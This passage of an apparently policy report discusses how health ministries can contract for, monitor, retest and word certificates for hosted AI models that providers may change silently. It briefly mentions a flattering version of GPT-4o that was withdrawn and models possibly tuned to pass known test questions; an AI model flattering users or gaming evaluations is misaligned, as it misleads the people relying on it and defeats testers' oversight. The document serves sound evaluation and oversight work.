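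Two of Abraham and Bucknall's conditions would need careful drafting. If testers had to notify the provider before a test, the provider could treat their requests differently from everyone else's. Testers should be able to give notice after collecting the answers and before publishing, which still leaves time to fix a dangerous flaw. The condition about commercial aims could also exclude paid testing firms, such as those in Singapore's programme. Asking whether the test serves a public purpose would make more sense than asking whether the tester earns money from it.

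### Clauses to ask for

A government that buys an AI service can ask in its contract for the provider to keep a model available, announce updates and permit testing. A safe harbour would not require the first two. Cloud companies already offer some of what the government would need.

| Clause | Closest existing offer | What the offer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A pinned version for a fixed term | Microsoft sets retirement 18 months after launch | Microsoft can retire a model early over security or compliance |
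| Advance notice of changes to any layer | Microsoft gives two weeks' notice of a new default version | Covers only model versions |
| Old and new versions side by side | Microsoft keeps the previous major version until it retires | Ends at retirement |
| A preserved snapshot for retesting | Anthropic keeps the weights of all publicly released models | Outsiders have no right to use them |
| A change log | Eight of nine developers publish one | Only two flag changes relevant to safety |
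| A right to test and publish | Three of nine developers don't restrict benchmarking | Customers get no express right |

According to Microsoft, Azure Government, its cloud service for US public bodies, lets customers choose whether each deployment moves to every new default version, moves only when its current version expires, or never moves automatically. With the third setting, the deployment stops working when the model is retired. That is inconvenient for a hospital, but much better for a tester than being redirected to another model, because an error message can't be mistaken for the old model's answers.

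If a model is available for 18 months after launch, a ministry that needs three months to test it and wants its approval to last a year would have to start testing within three months of the launch. Microsoft also limits a model to existing customers 12 months after launch, so a new tester could not use it after that to check an old result.

The clause should also list what must stay the same, since a provider's ordinary promise about a pinned model name may not cover the filters and serving software. The list could include the weights, numerical precision, hidden instructions, default settings, filters, tools and routing. If the provider won't freeze all of these, it could at least agree to give notice when it changes the rest.

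Reasonable notice depends on the change. A ministry might ask for six months before the provider retires a model and one month before a planned change to the hidden instructions. An urgent safety fix could take effect at once, with notice on the same day. The provider can't give advance notice of a fault like the one in Anthropic's routing in 2025, but it can promise to report it within a few days of discovering it.

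Amazon lets customers run two versions side by side for a limited time, so a tester can compare them on the same day. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, and says that Amazon won't move customers to a new model automatically. But once the notice period starts, existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. A ministry that tests twice a year could therefore lose access just when it needs to compare the two versions. It could avoid this by sending a few requests every week, which the cheap monitoring methods do anyway, or by asking Amazon to waive the rule.

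The developer's terms may apply even when a government buys a model through a cloud company. Amazon offers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol under OpenAI's notice periods and exceptions, and sets no separate minimum date. A buyer who relied on Amazon's general policy could therefore be wrong about the terms for this model.

Getting access to a preserved snapshot is the difficult part. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also acknowledges that researchers lose the ability to compare models when it retires one, and it hopes to make past models available again. A contract could give an authorised tester the right to query a retired version for, say, two years. The provider would also have to keep that version's hidden instructions and filters.

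Other companies already make exceptions for customers who pay. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and Amazon allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* lets customers of the data platform Databricks keep using some models past their end date by moving to reserved capacity.

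The change log could be the easiest clause to obtain. Only two of the nine developers offer a machine-readable log, but companies already publish some of the information that way. OpenAI's API can return a model's planned shutdown date, and Microsoft's reports the model version behind each deployment. A contract could require a similar dated entry for every change to a filter or hidden instruction, giving the layer changed and the reason but not the wording. The provider should also send the ministry a copy of each entry, so that the provider can't quietly edit the record later.

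The right to test should extend to firms and universities that test for the government, and it should let them use ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify as test accounts. The contract could give the provider 30 days to comment on the results before publication, but no power to block it.

### Freezing a flawed model

Pinning a model also preserves its faults. If a hospital's contract had required the flattering version of GPT-4o for a year, patients would have kept using a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

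The contract can require the provider to fix the public version at once and keep the faulty version available only to authorised testers. Most patients would never notice that the old version still existed, but testers need it to measure what the fix changed.

A provider could misuse any exception for urgent fixes by describing an ordinary cost saving as a safety measure. The contract should therefore require a written reason each time the provider uses the exception. OpenAI's policy does not seem to require one, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the exception applied to GPT-4.1.

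A ministry that freezes its model also misses improvements, and after 18 months it may be using a clearly worse product than the latest version. While both versions are available, it can test the new one and switch sooner if it is satisfied.

### The cost of keeping old versions

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason for restricting access to Gemini 2.5. Limited capacity is a reasonable objection to serving every old model to everyone, but a weaker objection to keeping a model for occasional tests.

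Amazon's prices give a rough idea of what it costs to test an older model. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026, some older models enter a period of extended access before they are withdrawn. The model's developer sets the price for that period. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana, lists the price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million tokens sent and $30 per million received. At those rates, a test with 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each and answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $33.

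That price is for a model Amazon was still serving to other customers. If a provider had to load a retired model for one ministry, it would need to set aside enough chips to hold the weights, and the ministry would probably have to pay for all of them. But the provider would need the chips for only a few days a year and could schedule the tests for quiet periods. Keeping a retired model ready around the clock for a hospital would cost far more.

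### What a government contract can't reach

A contract covers the service the government buys, which may not be the one its citizens use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from different customers at different times. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April, but only in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Developers can still use dated snapshots of GPT-4o through the API until 14 January 2027.

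A school with an education account therefore had seven more weeks than a pupil using ChatGPT at home. The school's contract, however well written, would not have given the pupil more time. OpenAI sometimes gives the public longer. In May 2026 it announced that its o3 model would stay in ChatGPT for another 90 days and GPT-4.5 for another 30.

A government could still use its contract to learn about changes to the public app. It could ask the provider to send the same dated change notices for the free version as for the one the government buys. This would place little burden on the provider, which wouldn't have to freeze the version that millions of people use. The notices would also be more useful to a consumer protection agency than a stable model that only civil servants can use.

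### Buying together

A large government can refuse to buy until it gets the terms it wants, but a provider may be unwilling to change its contract for a small state's order. The small state can instead choose a cloud service that already lets customers control upgrades. It can also download the weights of an open model, if one is good enough for the task, though it then has to run the model itself or trust a host.

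Several states could instead buy together under one contract. The provider would negotiate once and keep one set of snapshots. If reserving chips for a retired model cost $100,000 a year, ten countries splitting the bill equally would pay $10,000 each. They could also share the testing, with one country's institute checking medical answers and another's checking for fraud. They would all have to use the same version and settings, and each country would still need to test in its own languages.

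Countries buying together would have to agree on a product and an upgrade date, which could take longer than some models stay on sale. Members would also want different things. One might accept a slightly worse model in return for 18 months of stability, while another might want every improvement at once. A joint contract could set the same notice, testing and record-keeping terms for everyone and let each country choose when to upgrade.

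A provider may still refuse, particularly if the group's total spending is small compared with the provider's other business. The group has more influence if it is willing to buy from a competitor, so it should compare offers on these clauses as well as on price and quality. It could start with the clauses that cost a provider least, such as permission to test, a dated change log and notices about the public app. Keeping old versions running is more expensive, and the group will probably have to pay extra for it.

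## When to test again and what a certificate can state

Even with a good contract, a ministry has to decide which changes require a new test, and how long a result stays valid if it hears of no changes. In Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, when an audit result expires depends on whether the tested property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who decides when the model changes.

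### One model or a whole class

Some faults occur in only one model. For example, one version of an assistant might confuse two drug names and the next might not. Other properties are common to many models, probably because developers train them on similar data. Facchini gives the example of a preference for founders from prestigious universities, which appeared in all 16 test runs across five providers.

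An organisation that runs downloaded weights decides when its model changes, while one that uses an API leaves that decision to the provider. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | The organisation controls changes | The provider controls changes |
|---|---|---|
| Property of one model | The result holds until the organisation changes the model | The result can expire at any time, and the property may disappear with the model |
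| Property of a class | The result holds, and the next model will probably show the property too | The property persists, but its measured size can expire at any time |

Facchini studied only class-wide properties of models that a provider controls, so the other three cells are untested. When a provider controls the model, no single answer shows that an audit result has expired. An organisation that relies on the audit may be defending its system with evidence about a model it no longer uses.

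The theory may not apply to safety. Facchini deliberately chose a property that was large and present in every model, so it is not very surprising that the property persisted. Refusals depend partly on filters, which a company can replace in a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. Until someone shows that a safety failure persists across models in the same way, a ministry should assume that the failure is specific to one configuration.

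Facchini makes three main recommendations. Auditors should test classes of models by repeating a test across each provider's successive models. Providers should state in every response which version produced it. Providers should also be obliged to announce changes to a model, and those changes should trigger new audits.

Testing a class of products can support a general warning, for instance that investors should expect language models to favour graduates of prestigious universities. The size of that preference varied too much between models for such testing to support a certificate for one product.

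To follow the recommendation to retest on change, testers need a reliable sign that a change has occurred. Facchini suggests watching for retirement notices, redirects and changes in the configuration code that some APIs return, though Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's codes change too often to be useful.

### An interval for when nobody announces anything

A ministry that gets no notices and does no monitoring has to retest at fixed intervals. The best available basis for choosing one is the field study in which Chauvin and colleagues flagged 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. If changes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within t years is:

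1 − exp(−0.86 × t)

This gives 19 per cent for three months, 35 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for a year. To keep the chance below 10 per cent, the ministry would have to retest about every 45 days. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate.

| Changes per endpoint-year | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within a year | Interval for a 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
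| 0.43, the upper limit for OpenAI | 10% | 19% | 35% | 89 days |
| 0.86, the average in the largest field study | 19% | 35% | 58% | 45 days |
| 2.4, the rate in the later B3IT trial | 45% | 70% | 91% | 16 days |

The first row comes from OpenAI's record of no detected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. If the true rate were r changes a year, the chance of seeing none would be exp(−6.9 × r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.43, so a higher rate is unlikely. At 0.43, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of the system changing before a one-year certificate expired.

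Annual testing also leaves outdated results in use for long periods. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint tested annually would have changed since its last test about a third of the time. Testing every 45 days would reduce that to about 5 per cent.

All these figures are rough. Some of the alarms behind the average may have been false, and two of the 37 were duplicates, in which the free and paid versions of a model changed together. But the monitoring did not count small shifts, so the true rate may be higher. The average is weak evidence about closed models because it comes almost entirely from open-weight models.

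The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Chauvin and colleagues flagged three changes on one model at the host Nebius between August and October 2025, but none on 160 of the 189 endpoints they watched. Many of the changes may have had no effect on safety. A ministry could start by retesting every 45 days and, as it builds its own records, adjust the interval for each provider.

### How many questions a retest needs

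Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 2 per cent of a ministry's questions, and the ministry wants to know if that rate doubles. By the usual conventions, it accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real increase to 4 per cent. The number of questions it needs at each date is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

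The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two tests, and the last bracket is the difference the ministry wants to detect. With 1,140 questions, the ministry would expect about 23 unsafe answers in the first test and 46 in the second. With only 100, it would expect two and then four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2 to 3 per cent, would take about 3,800 questions at each date.

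The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the ministry wrote six paraphrases of each question and the answers within each group had a correlation of 0.5, it would need 3.5 times as many prompts, or about 4,000. Separate results in four languages would take 4,560 questions, or about 6,500 if the ministry corrected for making four comparisons.

Asking the same questions both times can reduce the number of questions needed, because difficult questions tend to stay difficult. If 3 per cent of the answers changed from safe to unsafe and 1 per cent changed the other way, about 780 questions would be enough. But the provider would then have seen all of them before the retest.

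Getting answers to 1,140 questions would cost about $7.50, assuming 200 tokens per question, 500 tokens per answer, and prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received. Grading is the main expense. If people read every answer and spend two minutes on each, a full test takes 38 hours of work.

### Three kinds of trigger

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each of which would give the provider a different duty.

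| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the hidden instructions, filters, search, routing, tools, computing budget or the software that splits text into word-pieces | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

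Abraham and Bucknall don't settle how large a shift should trigger a new test. The capability trigger also has a practical problem, because someone has to run the safety test to find out whether the results have changed. Testers therefore need a simpler check first, to decide when to run the safety test.

Under this scheme, a provider that loosened a filter would only have to log the change, unless refusals on the safety test changed significantly. A ministry could be stricter and run its own short test whenever the provider logs a new filter or new hidden instructions.

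In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that organisations using a model set their own limits in advance, one for each kind of risk. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95 per cent of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may have a security fault. Breaking any limit triggers a review.

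It is hard to choose limits that random variation won't break. If an unchanged model gets one answer in 200 wrong, it will break a limit of zero mistakes on a set of 100 questions about 39 per cent of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. In their small trial with 25 prompts, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change.

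A related proposal comes from *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper for the 2026 conference. It argues that researchers whose main claims depend on a hosted model should publish a small rerun kit. The kit would contain a few checks that the model should always pass, such as returning valid formatting, calling the right tool or refusing a certain request. It would also include a machine-readable record of the model and settings, and a script to repeat the checks.

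A ministry could publish such a kit with each certificate, so a hospital could quickly check its own assistant. If the check failed, the hospital would have good reason to contact the ministry. A pass would mean much less, because the kit is small and the provider can read it too.

### Fixed dates, triggers and known questions

A fixed retest date is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on the provider's honesty or the quality of the monitoring. But it wastes a lot of work. If the ministry chooses an interval in which the system has a 10 per cent chance of changing, about nine out of ten retests will examine an unchanged system.

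Triggers avoid most of that work but produce false alarms and alarms about trivial changes. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025, almost every check of the version hosted by DeepInfra set off an alarm, while no check of the version served by the model's developer, Moonshot, did. Requiring a full test after every alarm would have been unworkable for the DeepInfra version. A ministry could reasonably refuse to certify an endpoint that unstable and test the developer's own service instead.

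Retesting after a change and retesting on a schedule work well together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models to label data, recommends rerunning a fixed set of items whenever the provider, version, numerical precision or settings change. For long projects, it also recommends regular checks, for example every quarter.

Neither approach works if the provider has tuned its model to the test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping some secret, though they expect this to reduce the problem, not solve it. Ristea and Mavroudis propose using a public set of questions that anyone can check and a private set that changes over time. If the model's answers to the public questions stay the same while its answers to the private ones change, the provider may have adapted the model to the public questions.

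A ministry can apply the same idea to its safety test. It writes 2,280 questions, splits them at random into two halves, and uses one half for the first test and the other for the retest. The random split makes the halves about equally difficult on average, so using new questions won't bias the comparison. If the ministry also repeats the first half and the model has improved only on those questions, the ministry has reason to suspect that the model was tuned to them.

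The provider can store any question it receives, so the ministry has to keep writing new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests that companies promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' questions without permission. A ministry with a contract could ask for the same promise, but one that tests through ordinary accounts should assume the provider has kept every question.

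### A procedure for a small state

A health ministry that wants to certify 20 endpoints with only a few staff could use quick checks to decide when to run a short safety test, and the short test to decide when to run a full one.

1. Run the full test of 1,140 questions, and repeat part of it the same day to measure normal variation. Collect a baseline for the cheap checks.
2. Check each endpoint every day with the cheapest method it supports, and read the provider's change log.
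3. If an alarm persists the next day, or the provider announces a relevant change, mark the certificate "under review" and run a short safety test of 200 questions within a week.
4. If the short test finds a shift in behaviour, or the provider has replaced the model, run the full test. Otherwise, restore the certificate and collect a new baseline.
5. Run the short test every three months and the full test every year, even without an alarm, since the cheap checks can miss changes to filters.

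The daily checks cost very little. In the B3IT trial, Chauvin and colleagues put the average cost of hourly checks at $0.52 per endpoint per year, or about $10 for 20 similar endpoints. Leshin and colleagues point out that B3IT's nearly tied prompts may stop working after a change, but finding new ones and recording a baseline cost less than a cent per endpoint in the trial.

The short test needs carefully chosen questions. With 200 ordinary questions at each date, the smallest rise in unsafe answers the ministry could reliably detect is from 2 to about 8 per cent. Borderline questions can reveal smaller changes. Suppose one question in ten is borderline and only those produce unsafe answers. An overall rise from 2 to 4 per cent is then a rise from 20 to 40 per cent among the borderline questions, which about 80 of them at each date would be enough to detect. The ministry could use 100 borderline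 questions and 100 ordinary ones, in case the model starts failing on questions that aren't borderline.

If the ministry picks the borderline questions because they produced unsafe answers, some will have done so by chance and will look safer in the next test, even if the product hasn't changed. The ministry should therefore ask the chosen questions again straight away and use the new answers as the baseline.

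At two minutes an answer, a short test takes almost seven hours to grade. With 0.86 alarms per endpoint a year, the ministry would investigate about 17. If five of those led to a full test, grading would take the following time each year:

| Approach for 20 endpoints | Short tests | Full tests | Hours of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 45 days | 0 | 160 | 6,080 |
| Staged procedure | 77 | 25 | About 1,460 |

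The staged procedure would keep roughly one person busy, instead of three or four. Both approaches would take less staff time if a language model graded the answers and people checked a sample. Even if alarms were three times as frequent, the staged procedure would take less than half as much time as the alternative, provided the same share of alarms led to full tests.

A consumer app rarely allows the cheap checks, so the ministry could run the short test by hand every 45 days. At one minute to enter each question and two to grade the answer, each run would take ten hours, or about 80 hours a year per app.

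### Wording the certificate

Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if the name in it reliably leads people to the system that was tested, for as long and as widely as they are meant to rely on the claim. A claim about an ordinary API name is usually unbound. A certificate alone can't bind such a claim, but it can state exactly what the ministry tested and what would end the certificate's validity.

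*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the auditor flags or downgrades it when they change. The proposal also warns auditors not to overreact to small changes, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. A ministry therefore has to write its own conditions. For a fictional product, the certificate might read:

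> From 1 to 5 March 2027, the Ministry of Health tested the model "example-health-2" through ExampleCo's API, using an ordinary paid account in this country. Web search was off, and all other settings were at their defaults. ExampleCo gave the version as "example-health-2-2027-01-15", which the Ministry could not verify. The Ministry asked 1,140 medical questions in Swahili, and its graders judged 23 answers (2.0 per cent) unsafe under the published criteria. Allowing for chance, the true rate for questions of this kind was probably between 1.3 and 3.0 per cent. This result does not cover ExampleCo's chat app, the same model offered by other companies, other languages or other subjects. The Ministry checks this endpoint daily, but its checks can miss changes, especially to safety filters. If it detects a lasting change, or ExampleCo announces a relevant one, it will mark this certificate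 "under review" in its public register. This certificate lapses on 5 March 2028, or earlier if ExampleCo replaces, redirects or retires the model, a new full test supersedes this one, or the Ministry cannot complete a review within 30 days.

The sentence about the unverified version may embarrass the provider, but the ministry can remove it if the provider supplies better evidence, such as a hash of the weights backed by hardware attestation. The ministry should still specify in the certificate which parts of the serving stack that evidence covers.

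The final date is only a limit, because at 0.86 changes a year the endpoint will probably change before then. Buyers should therefore check the register before relying on the certificate. If the ministry can't afford the daily checks and quarterly tests, it should delete the sentences about them and set a much earlier final date, perhaps 45 days after the test.

A lapse means only that the ministry no longer vouches for the result, not that the product has become unsafe. Facchini argues that anyone who claims an old audit result is still valid should have to prove it. Under that rule, a provider that wants to keep its certificate after an update has a reason to explain what changed and help the ministry retest quickly.
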